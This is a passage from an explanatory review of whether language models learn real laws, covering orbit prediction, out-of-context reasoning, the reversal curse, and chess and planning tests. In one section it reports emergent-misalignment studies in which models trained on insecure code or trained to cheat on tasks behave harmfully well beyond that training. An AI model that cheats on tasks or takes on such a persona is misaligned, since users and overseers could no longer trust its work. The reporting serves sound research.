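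The paper prints part of one prompt, and a short calculation shows the inverse-square pattern that the models missed. At position (−26.06, −7.01), the squared distance from the Sun is 728.3 and the outcome is 0.00002908, so their product is 0.0212. The product is also 0.0212 at (−26.04, −7.08). Someone who suspected an inverse-square law could check it against the other eight points and then fill in every gap. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the answer is 0.0212 / 656.5, or about 0.0000323.

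Newton's law must have appeared many times in the training data of all three models. The test shows that they didn't apply it reliably to unlabelled numbers, but not why. They may have failed to identify a force, or identified it and then made mistakes while doing hundreds of calculations. The test also used only five systems per model, so the result is preliminary.

### Ellipses with a long context, forces with a short one

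Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit transformer failed because of how its designers set it up, starting with the 7,000 bins. Each bin has its own vector, which starts out random, so at first the network has no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. After training, the best direction they could find in the vectors for predicting the bins' positions had an R² of only 0.86. When positions were read off along this direction, a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. They reason that a network without a good map of positions can't work out distances, let alone forces.

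In a simpler experiment with waves on a line, they found that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much training data to get an equally good map. But the diagnosis may be incomplete, because the original transformer predicted positions very accurately. It must therefore have had some usable record of where the bins were, perhaps in a form that their method couldn't read.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that the network predicted orbits less well. Liu and colleagues explain that when a network predicts many steps in a row, each small error becomes part of its next input, and the predicted planet soon falls into the Sun or flies away. They therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own errors. When the amount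 of noise was right, the network predicted better from continuous coordinates than from bins at every size of training set.

They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two. If a planet is now at position r(t), a good estimate of its next position is

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a(t) is the acceleration that gravity causes. Suppose that the time step is 0.2, and that a planet at (1, 0) has just come from (0.9801, −0.1987). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.0199, 0.1987). In the units Liu and colleagues use, gravity accelerates it towards the Sun at a rate of 1, which moves it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04. This gives (0.9799, 0.1987), and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

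When the context held two positions, linear probes recovered the force from the network's activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, and the shape of the ellipse with an R² of roughly 0.9. When it held 100 positions, they recovered the length, width and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of roughly 0.9. The change was gradual at context lengths in between. Liu and colleagues call the networks that encode the force better Newtonian and those that encode the ellipse better Keplerian.

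The long context gave better predictions of the orbit. This makes sense because a small error in one of two positions distorts the estimate of the planet's speed, while fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages such errors out. A developer who chose a model only by its predictions would therefore choose the Keplerian one.

### What the reply leaves open

Liu and colleagues show that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent gravitational force without anyone building the law of gravity into it. That refutes any claim that transformers are incapable of this, but Vafa and colleagues hadn't made that claim. Vafa told MIT that they were asking only whether AI systems had made the leap from predictions to world models yet, not whether they could.

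In their reply, Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the original test by fine-tuning their networks to predict forces or applying the inductive bias probe, so they haven't shown that their Newtonian network would learn a new task from a few examples. They also didn't edit the represented force or ellipse to see whether the predictions changed, as researchers did with the board in Othello-GPT.

Liu and colleagues also used simpler orbits. Their star had the same mass in every system, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied it from one system to another. This is why two positions are enough. When the star's mass is unknown, two positions give a planet's velocity but not how strongly the star pulls, so a network needs at least a third. The Newtonian network has learned how one particular star pulls on planets. It has no quantity for the star's mass, so it couldn't answer the question about a heavier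 Sun either.

Restricting the input to two positions also accounts for much of the result. A straight-line prediction from two positions leaves out the acceleration, so a network that predicts accurately from them has to calculate the acceleration in some form. The experimenters had to know that two was the right number, so the restriction builds in a weak hint about the physics.

### Does fine-tuning damage what it measures?

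Another reply is that fine-tuning changes the network's parameters and may destroy the knowledge that the experimenter hoped to find. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned model's estimates. A probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to estimate.

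They also found that speed and distance from the star became harder to read from the fine-tuned network, but mass did not. Every star in their copy of the fine-tuning data had the same mass as the Sun. They suggest that training on such narrow examples can cause the network to lose information about quantities it would need in other cases.

The probe's estimates were off by 24.5% on average, and Internò and colleagues chose which layer to probe by looking at results on the test sets, which favours their method. The formula they recovered adds an extra term in distance and stellar mass to a 1/r² term, so it is not Newton's law. A network could represent a rough estimate of force without representing an exact rule for it.

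Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, networks predicted the next state badly, and a probe for total energy was off by 140%. After fine-tuning, the error was 18%, apparently because the network had learned the energy during the test. Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is a poor way to measure what a model already contains. But Vafa and colleagues wanted to know how a model behaves when people adapt it to a new task. If adapting the model with a few examples erases the force, a scientist who does so still gets inaccurate forces. Both studies can be right, because what a network contains can differ from what it uses when it learns.

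Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept next-token prediction but gave their networks extra help, then fine-tuned them with 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the direction of each predicted force by its cosine, which is 1 when it matches the true direction and 0 when the two are at right angles. The plain network averaged 0.34 over sixteen orbits. A network that used positions relative to the star, and had also learned how its representation of each body changes over time, averaged 0.54. When the star's mass doubled, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41. These are poor results for a quantity that is easy to find, since the force on a planet always points at its star. The results come from one training run per design, with networks trained on 100,000 orbits instead of 10 million.

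Christou and colleagues also found that a model can predict better without following physical laws more closely. Angular momentum depends on a planet's distance, speed and direction, and stays constant along an undisturbed orbit. Adding a component that calculates how the bodies move relative to each other cut the network's squared position error from 0.20 to 0.06, but the drift in angular momentum along its predicted orbits rose from 0.45 to 0.61.

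### Are Kepler's ellipses a law?

Liu and colleagues describe their Keplerian network as a curve-fitter that is "effectively memorizing the training distribution", which understates the value of the ellipse it uses. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts two systems that predict where Mars will appear in the sky. The first draws a smooth curve through the recorded angles. The second works out where the Earth and Mars are on their orbits and derives the angles from that simpler description.

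An ellipse also applies to cases that no training sequence contains. Around a given star, four numbers are enough to predict a planet's position at any future time: the orbit's size, elongation and orientation, and the planet's place on it. So the ellipse is a domain law in the sense used here, as long as nothing disturbs the planet. The planet's position and velocity in a plane are also four numbers, and either set can be calculated from the other. The Keplerian and Newtonian networks may therefore contain much the same information in different forms.

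The difference between the forms matters when something disturbs the planet. Suppose a passing object changes a planet's velocity halfway through a sequence. A network that uses only the last two positions should be right again after two steps. A network that fits one ellipse to 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one until the old positions had dropped out of its context. The ellipse is a heuristic that works for only some of the motion gravity produces. Training a network on sequences with such disturbances would favour learning more than ellipses, and testing it on them would show whether it had.

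### From orbits to textbooks

The orbit transformer had to infer Newton's law from positions alone, but a language model trained on physics textbooks is given the law along with an explanation. Textbooks also apply the law to many things besides planetary orbits, such as cannonballs, tides and satellites. Newton's law helps predict the solution to a problem about tides, whereas the formula for an ellipse doesn't. If the compression argument is right, training on a physics library should therefore favour learning the causal law more than training on any number of undisturbed orbits would.

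The orbit transformer's failure is therefore weak evidence that language models lack Newton's law. The success of Liu and colleagues' network is equally weak evidence that they have it, since no developer restricts a language model to the last two words. The three language models in the appendix come closest to the textbook case, and they may have struggled because they didn't recognise that a familiar law applied. To test this, researchers could give a model the same positions and outcomes twice, labelling the outcomes as forces only once. If the model succeeded only with the label, its ability to use the law would depend on how the question was worded.

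## Rules implied by documents that never state them

The evidence for a rule is often scattered over many documents in a corpus, none of which states the rule. To test whether a capable language model can infer such a rule, researchers can fine-tune it on documents that each give one piece of the evidence, then ask it for the rule with none of the documents in the prompt. No single document contains the answer, so the model can't succeed by repeating one. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) call the ability to infer the rule this way inductive out-of-context reasoning.

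### Finding a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues gave code names such as "City 50337" to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short questions and answers for each city. One document gave the distance between Santiago and City 50337 as 11,800 km. Others gave only a compass direction, such as that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the coded one, so the model couldn't just name a near neighbour. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, which made the distances harder to match with published figures.

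A small version with three known cities shows how distances can identify a place. The table gives true distances in kilometres.

| Candidate | From Moscow | From Cairo | From Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2,490 | 3,210 | 5,510 |
| London | 2,500 | 3,510 | 5,220 |
| A point in the desert of Uzbekistan | 2,490 | 3,210 | 9,470 |

A city 2,500 km from Moscow could be anywhere on a circle that passes close to both Paris and London. A distance of 3,200 km from Cairo favours Paris over London, but the circles around Moscow and Cairo also cross in Uzbekistan. A distance of 5,500 km from Montreal rules out Uzbekistan and leaves Paris. The distances in the documents have errors added, so each one gives a band rather than an exact circle. A document could put Paris anywhere from 3,000 to 3,400 km from Cairo, and London anywhere from 3,300 to 3,700 km, so a figure of 3,300 km fits both. A learner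 therefore has to combine many documents and know roughly where the other cities are.

Treutlein and colleagues asked fine-tuned models which city a code stood for, and the models named the right one 56% of the time. The researchers also asked which of five foods, four of them from nearby countries, people commonly eat in that city. The models gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing, although the fine-tuning documents never mentioned food.

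A model might answer "Paris" to any question about an unknown city because Paris is famous. To account for this, the researchers used a baseline for open questions that measured how often the models gave the same answer when asked about the other codes. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models beat both baselines. The researchers also put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and had it answer without writing out any steps. It did no better than the baseline. The fine-tuned models therefore probably identified the city during fine-tuning, rather than recalling the documents and working it out when asked.

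The experiment did give the models one large hint. Every document came with an instruction explaining that a company uses codes for cities around the world, so the models didn't have to infer that the codes stood for cities.

The method failed with Ankara. The models answered "Istanbul" even when the documents included distances to nearby places in Turkey. They could tell London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul (roughly 350 km), so a lack of precision doesn't explain the error. Treutlein and colleagues attribute it to a bias from pretraining towards well-known cities, and they chose their five cities to avoid this bias. A system that located places on an internal map and then read off the name should not have this problem. The models behaved more as if they were choosing from a list of famous cities and stopping at one that fitted fairly well.

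### Coins and functions

In the coin task, each document reported a single flip of one of four coins, usually as the output of a few lines of code. Two of the coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins had a 70% chance of landing on their favoured side in half of the fine-tuning runs and an 80% chance in the others. A single flip provides almost no information about the size of the bias. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips, in which the first should land on its favoured side about 85 times and the second about 98 times.

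Every model preferred 80% when asked to choose between 70% and 80%, but the models trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly. The researchers could correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models from the strength of this preference alone. GPT-3.5 could identify which side a coin favoured, but it failed to distinguish biased coins from fair ones. The models also overestimated the bias, giving a probability of over 90% to the favoured side of an 80% coin.

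The function task used 19 simple functions, such as "add 14" and "divide by 3 and round down", each named with six random letters. Each document gave the output for one input, so a document about the division function might show only that 19 gives 6. Treutlein and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 to define each function in Python code. As a baseline, they measured how often it gave a function's correct definition when asked about the other functions. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5% of the time.

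GPT-3.5 could define most of the simplest functions and calculate inputs from outputs, but it had more trouble with functions such as "multiply by −5 and add 3". It wrote the correct definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but almost never that of x + 5, for which it often gave x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. In a separate run, it did well with x + 883, so unfamiliar or large constants weren't the obstacle. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the model had learned that x + 5 adds a small number but struggled to state which one. A model that fails to state a rule may therefore still be able to apply it.

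Names make these tasks easier, because the model can attach what it learns to "City 50337" or to a string of letters. In another task, each document contained three examples of one of two unnamed functions. GPT-3.5 identified the pair of functions more often than the baseline, but still scored poorly. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both models.

### Facts that work in only one direction

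These successes are surprising because language models can fail at a much simpler task. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They worded each fact in 30 ways, with the name always first for some facts and the description always first for others.

When the training text put a description before a name, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of questions in the same order, but the right description for only 0.1% of questions in the reverse order. When the name came first in training, its accuracy was 50% in the same order and 0% in reverse. After training on "Daphne Barrington is the director", the model gave her name no higher a probability than a random name when asked who directed the film. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The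 models failed on reversed questions although their training data included other facts in both orders, which could have taught them that such facts are reversible.

When the prompt contains "A is B", the models can answer a question that asks what B is. So they have the rule that identity works both ways, but they don't apply it to what they store during training.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. When asked about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it could name the parent 79% of the time, but given those parents' names, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals.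 But Llama-1 models without such training had the same difficulty.

The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that training a model on each text a second time, with the order reversed but names kept intact, also helps. The documents contain the same information in both cases, so the curse is a limit of one method of learning from text rather than of text itself.

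### Joining two separate facts

Another basic test is whether a model can combine two facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on separate documents containing invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models had learned the individual facts almost perfectly, and they usually answered correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, all four models, including GPT-4o, performed at chance.

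The training data for this test included 450 other sets of facts with their combined questions and answers, so the models had many examples of the task. One possible explanation is that a network works through its layers in order, so it can't use the first fact to look up the second if it has stored the second in an earlier layer. Balesni and colleagues therefore forced Llama 3 8B to store the facts in the right order, but its accuracy did not improve.

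Llama 3 8B did rise above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document, and also when it had learned one of them in pretraining. For instance, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. Its accuracy on such questions was about 20%, compared with about 65% when the researchers asked directly about real things such as Scala, so it often knew both facts but couldn't combine them.

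The food questions in the city task have the same structure. The new information links City 50337 to Paris, and the pretraining data already included information about French food. The models' success on these questions is therefore consistent with the result about Scala.

### Why some connections form and others don't

In the city task, training can improve thousands of distance predictions with a single change, by making the network process "City 50337" much as it processes "Paris". The network can then use what it has already learned about Paris to predict the distances.

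Linking the city to Paris can compress the data. In steps of 100 km, there are about 200 possible distances between two places on Earth, so storing one takes about 7.6 bits and storing 500 takes about 3,800. Picking out Paris from 10,000 known cities takes about 13 bits. The model must still encode the random errors, at roughly 2 bits per distance, which brings the total to about 1,000 bits. The same link also connects the city to what the model already knows about French food, with no extra storage.

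Learning to reverse a fact doesn't reduce a model's prediction error in the same way. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington penalises the model for failing to predict the film after her name, so it learns to produce the film when given the name. Learning to produce the name when given the film would help with later questions, but it doesn't improve this prediction. Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation.

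The questions in the city task also run in the direction of training, from the code to the city. When Treutlein and colleagues asked which code belonged to a place in France, they listed the codes as options, so a model could check each one in that direction. The function task did require a reversal, from output to input. But a model that has linked a name to "add 14" can work out the input by subtracting 14, without having stored any pairs in reverse.

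Balesni and colleagues suggest that models fail to combine two new facts because they represent the shared name differently in each. "Hay" is the output of the first fact and the input to the second, and training on the facts separately does not require the network to use the same internal representation for both. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) similarly attributes the reversal curse to a failure to bind a name's different roles into one concept. This would also explain why familiar shared names help. Pretraining documents mention Scala in many positions, so the network may already have a concept of it that works in both roles. Balesni and colleagues do not explain their own result with familiar facts, though, and nobody has yet confirmed this explanation.

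### Old bird names

Fine-tuning can also have effects far from the subject of the documents. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model trained only to associate numbers with places, such as 91 with "Danzig", the German name of a city now in Poland. The model then brought up German nationalism and Nazi-era history without being asked.

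The bird result could arise in much the same way as the city result. Old bird names appear in old books, alongside old opinions and old technology. A shift towards nineteenth-century writing makes all the old names more probable at once, along with the other features of that writing. The model would then have inferred something about the documents' author, without necessarily learning anything about birds.

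A related experiment gives better evidence for this reading. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that training a model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a computer security course. The difference must therefore have come from what the documents implied about why the code was written.

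*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) looked for such an implied character, or persona, in a model's internal activity and found a pattern that was present before fine-tuning and shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing it throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns to web documents about villains and domination.

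A new behaviour may spread further when the training situation is closer to the model's usual character. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models trained to cheat on tasks while playing a character called Playful Mentor. The researchers measured how narrowly the cheating stayed tied to that character, and the result was 18.5 points. When they had first trained the character to respond like the model's default one, the result was −0.1 points, meaning the cheating spread beyond the character.

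*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the explanation in terms of characters. It argues that researchers should explain these effects by how the training data relates to what the model already represents, without treating models as people. The two accounts may be compatible, since "a nineteenth-century author" can be a convenient name for a pattern that many documents share. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the spread varies from question to question, and that they could predict a model's scores after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand.

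People find such effects hard to predict. Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets and asked them to predict a side effect. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right in 86%. Yet the effects can follow regular patterns once training has begun. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that how often a persona appears in the training domain predicts how often it appears in other domains, even for models not used to fit the relationship. The predictions were much better for a flattering persona (a median R² of 0.94) than for an unsafe one (0.67).

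Imitating a type of author can still require real knowledge about the world. To write convincingly as someone from 1860, a model needs to know what people knew then, which tools they used and which events hadn't happened yet. If its answers matched the period on subjects that the fine-tuning never mentioned, it would have a compact rule that applied to many subjects. But that rule would describe what people wrote, including their errors. Even a model that had learned the laws of the physical world should sometimes contradict them when imitating an author from 1860.

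### Selecting a rule or learning one

None of these experiments shows that fine-tuning taught a model a new law. GPT-3.5's pretraining data already covered Paris, biased coins and addition. Few documents are likely to define x + 883, but the function only combines addition, which the model had already learned, with a particular number. If it can be any whole number from −1,000 to 1,000, the fine-tuning documents need to supply only 11 bits to specify it.

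Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, provide evidence that success depends on the state of the pretrained model before fine-tuning. They repeated the city and function tests on versions of OLMo 3, an openly available model, saved at different points in pretraining. The ability to name the city or function appeared and disappeared between versions, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. They suspect that the internal representations fine-tuning relies on can break and recover as pretraining continues.

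A similar dependence appears with relations between facts. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) measured how nearly linear each relation was in a model's internal activity before fine-tuning and how well the relation generalised afterwards. Across 17 relations, the correlation was between about 0.86 and 0.94 for most models. This fits the idea that fine-tuning works best when it can use an existing structure, but the correlation alone doesn't establish the cause, because relations that are common in the corpus might be both more linear and easier to learn.

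Even if fine-tuning only selects a rule, the result is still evidence about what the model learned in pretraining. A model that can define, invert and apply "add 14" under a meaningless new name has done more than memorise particular sums. The city task is less clear, because the web has many tables of distances between major cities. The errors added to the distances prevent an exact match, but a model could still identify Paris by finding the city whose published distances are closest, without having anything like a map.

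Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving a code name to an uninhabited spot in the Pacific that is far from any famous city and is not in any distance table. They could fine-tune a model on the spot's distances to some cities, then ask for its distances to others. A model with a usable map should get these right even though the spot has no existing name it could select, while a model that relies on known cities should give the distances from some other place.

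## Changing the familiarity of a task while keeping its rules

Someone who knows how a knight moves can move it legally in any chess position, including one that would never arise in a game. Similarly, a model that has learned a domain law should perform just as well when the wording or situation changes but the law doesn't, while a model that relies on recall or the usual wording should do worse. Researchers can therefore compare a model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same kind of problem, even if they can't inspect its training data. They have done this with chess positions, planning puzzles and school mathematics, and they use similar designs with stories about people's beliefs and games whose rules a model must discover.

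Unfamiliar problems are often harder too, though. A model that follows the right rule but has a small chance of a slip at each step will fail longer problems more often, as with borderline carries in long sums. So a drop in accuracy is good evidence that the model hasn't learned the law only if the unfamiliar problems need no more work, or if the researchers can estimate how much of the drop the extra work explains.

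The type of change also matters. Giving objects new names leaves a problem formally identical. Putting chess pieces on strange squares keeps the rules but may make them harder to apply. Asking for arithmetic in base 9 changes one of the rules, and a model could know base-10 arithmetic perfectly and still be unable to adapt it.

### Chess positions that nobody has played

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared three sets of 500 positions:

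- **Common positions** each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players. They come from openings, which books and websites discuss at length.
- **Random-play positions** arise after ten random legal moves by each side. None of them is in the database, but they still resemble the early part of a game.
- **Random-placement positions** have both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on randomly chosen squares. Such boards are extremely unlikely in real play, and some are impossible.

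The researchers gave each model a position as a line of text and asked for the strongest move in two standard notations, with a short reason. They counted illegal moves and used the chess engine Stockfish to measure how much each legal move worsened the player's position. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves. The GPT figures are for one notation and the rest are for the other. Every model ran at its lowest reasoning setting except in the row marked "moderate".

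| Model | Common | Random play | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash broke the rules in one of 500 common positions and in more than half of the positions with randomly placed pieces. A model that does little reasoning can therefore almost always make legal moves in book openings but often fail to apply the rules of chess on an arbitrary board.

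### Why illegal moves are better evidence than bad ones

The models' legal moves also got worse as the positions became less familiar. Even when Pleiss and colleagues left out illegal moves, the GPT models at their lowest settings did no better in random-placement positions than choosing legal moves at random. But how much a bad move loses depends heavily on the position. Most sensible opening moves lose little, whereas a single careless move on a random board can lose the game. In one example, White can win by moving the king out of check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning identified the check but took a piece instead, a legal move that worsened its position by the equivalent of almost ten pawns. The average loss of Leela Chess Zero, a strong neural-network engine, also varied widely, from 0.04 pawns in its best set of positions to 0.54 in its worst.

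The rules for legal moves are the same on every board, and checking a move against them takes no strategic judgement. The player works out where the pieces stand, makes the move, and sees whether it leaves the king under attack. A player who knows the rules might need longer on a strange board but shouldn't break them more often. Pleiss and colleagues support this by citing an experiment in which both novices and experts detected checks with less than 1% error, whether the pieces appeared as familiar symbols or unfamiliar letters. But detecting a check is simpler than finding a move, and nobody has given people the 500 random-placement boards, so the study lacks a human baseline.

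Difficulty also partly affects the legality results. The player to move is in check in 54% of the random-placement positions, compared with 0.4% of the common ones. A player in check must end the attack on the king, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. Depending on the model, positions with a check account for between 57% and 97% of all illegal moves on random-placement boards. Excluding these positions weakens the trend but doesn't remove it. For example, when GPT-4o was not in check, its rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in positions from random play to 51.7% in random-placement positions.

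### GPT-5 with more reasoning

At moderate reasoning effort, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the 500 random-play positions, none of which is in the database. Almost all of its remaining errors on the random-placement boards were failures to get out of check. It broke the rules in 21.9% of the positions where it was in check and 0.9% of the others. The model seems to know how the pieces move but to apply the rule about check unreliably.

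Pleiss and colleagues emphasise a different result, reporting that reasoning widened the relative gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions. In their results, the average loss on random-placement boards was about 16 times the loss on common boards without reasoning and about 25 times with it. Their appendix has the data to test this claim. The table uses the moves in the second notation and gives losses in hundredths of a pawn.

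| GPT-5's average loss | Common | Random placement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal reasoning, illegal moves scored as 1,000 | 55.5 | 838.0 | 15 |
| Moderate reasoning, illegal moves scored as 1,000 | 9.3 | 286.8 | 31 |
| Minimal reasoning, legal moves only | 26.3 | 537.2 | 20 |
| Moderate reasoning, legal moves only | 9.3 | 185.8 | 20 |

For legal moves alone, the ratio hardly changes. It widened overall because illegal moves disappeared on common boards but not on random ones, where each still counts as a loss of 1,000. The absolute gap narrowed from 782 to 278. The comparison of legal moves is also flawed, because GPT-5 with minimal reasoning found a legal move on only 35% of the random-placement boards, and those may have been the easier ones. Still, the claim that reasoning widened the gap depends on how one scores illegal moves.

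The researchers suggest that written reasoning works mainly by improving retrieval. They note that GPT-5 wrote about 17,000 tokens per random-placement position and 3,400 per common one, and so gained less from each token. But a player who checks every move against the rules would also need more steps on an unfamiliar board. Retrieval also does not easily explain how GPT-5 cut its illegal moves from 65.0% to 12.4% on boards that had just been generated at random. Their finding that progress slowed between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is also limited, because they measured it with GPT-5's reasoning set to its minimum.

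### Unfinished answers and one way of describing the board

Some of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on random-placement boards came from how it answered rather than from chess errors. In 200 of its 500 answers, it began reasoning in prose and reached the 1,024-token limit. The prompt had asked for a short answer in a fixed format, so Pleiss and colleagues counted these answers as illegal unless they contained a legal move. Excluding all 200 lowers the rate of illegal answers from 72.0% to 54.3%. That figure isn't a fair estimate either, because Claude may have written most about the hardest positions, and excluding those would make the rate too low.

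The models might also have misread the board. The prompts described each position in a standard notation that lists the pieces row by row and uses digits for empty squares. For example, "r3k2r" describes a row with a rook, three empty squares, a king, two empty squares and another rook. Common positions produce familiar strings, while random boards produce strings that the model's software may split into unusual tokens. Pleiss and colleagues reply that dependence on familiar strings would itself be a failure to generalise. But a model could misread a position and still know how a bishop moves. They tried only one notation, so their results can't show whether the models misread the positions or didn't know the rules.

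### Planning with blocks that "crave" each other

Planning problems offer a cleaner comparison, because researchers can change all the words without changing the problem. The usual example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks into specified stacks. The hand can pick up, put down, stack and unstack blocks, but it can hold only one at a time and can't take a block from under another. In the disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", and "A is on B" becomes "A craves B". The prompt still explains when each action is possible and what it does.

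*PlanBench* (2022), a collection of such problems, points out that the two versions are the same problem for a standard planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal. If a language model solves only the ordinary version, it must be using what the words usually mean.

Early models got nearly all of their success by relying on familiar wording. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 and InstructGPT found the shortest plan for at most 8 of 600 disguised problems, which kept the rules but replaced the familiar words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested later models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best of the ordinary language models solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but all of them solved fewer than 5% of the disguised ones. GPT-4 reached just 10% even when the prompt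 explained what each disguised word stood for, so deciphering the words wasn't the only obstacle.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better than earlier models. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of those in which random strings replaced the words.

Adding blocks lowered o1-preview's success rate even more than changing the names did. It solved only 23.6% of 110 undisguised problems with up to 20 blocks and at least 20 steps. Occasional slips can't easily explain this. If each step had the same chance of going wrong in short and long plans, the model's 97.8% success rate on short plans would imply that it completed 64% of forty-step plans, even if all the short plans had only two steps. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that a cap on the length of its reasoning lowered its scores. o1-preview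 also struggled to recognise impossible goals, and produced a full plan for 54% of the impossible undisguised problems.

### Current reasoning models

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 newly written problems in eight planning domains, including some with hundreds of blocks. Each problem had two versions, one with ordinary names and one with every name replaced by a random string. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table shows how many problems each system solved, including Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning conventional planner.

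| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems when the names in them were meaningless. But it wrote much more reasoning for these problems, so meaningful names had reduced the reasoning it needed.

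A model might still recognise a well-known puzzle under its disguise. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often did so in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban. It never identified the puzzle in the other four. Disguise lowered its total by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, its total should have fallen much more in the domains it didn't recognise. These results are strong evidence that at least one current model can plan from stated rules without help from familiar words.

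In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of 50 Mystery Blocksworld problems without a planner's help, while GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. But GPT-5.4 solved only 21.3% of the problems in Depots, where the words aren't disguised, so strange words aren't its main difficulty. A language model graded the answers against a reference solution. This is less reliable than simulating the plan, because a problem can have several valid plans.

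### New names can do more than remove clues

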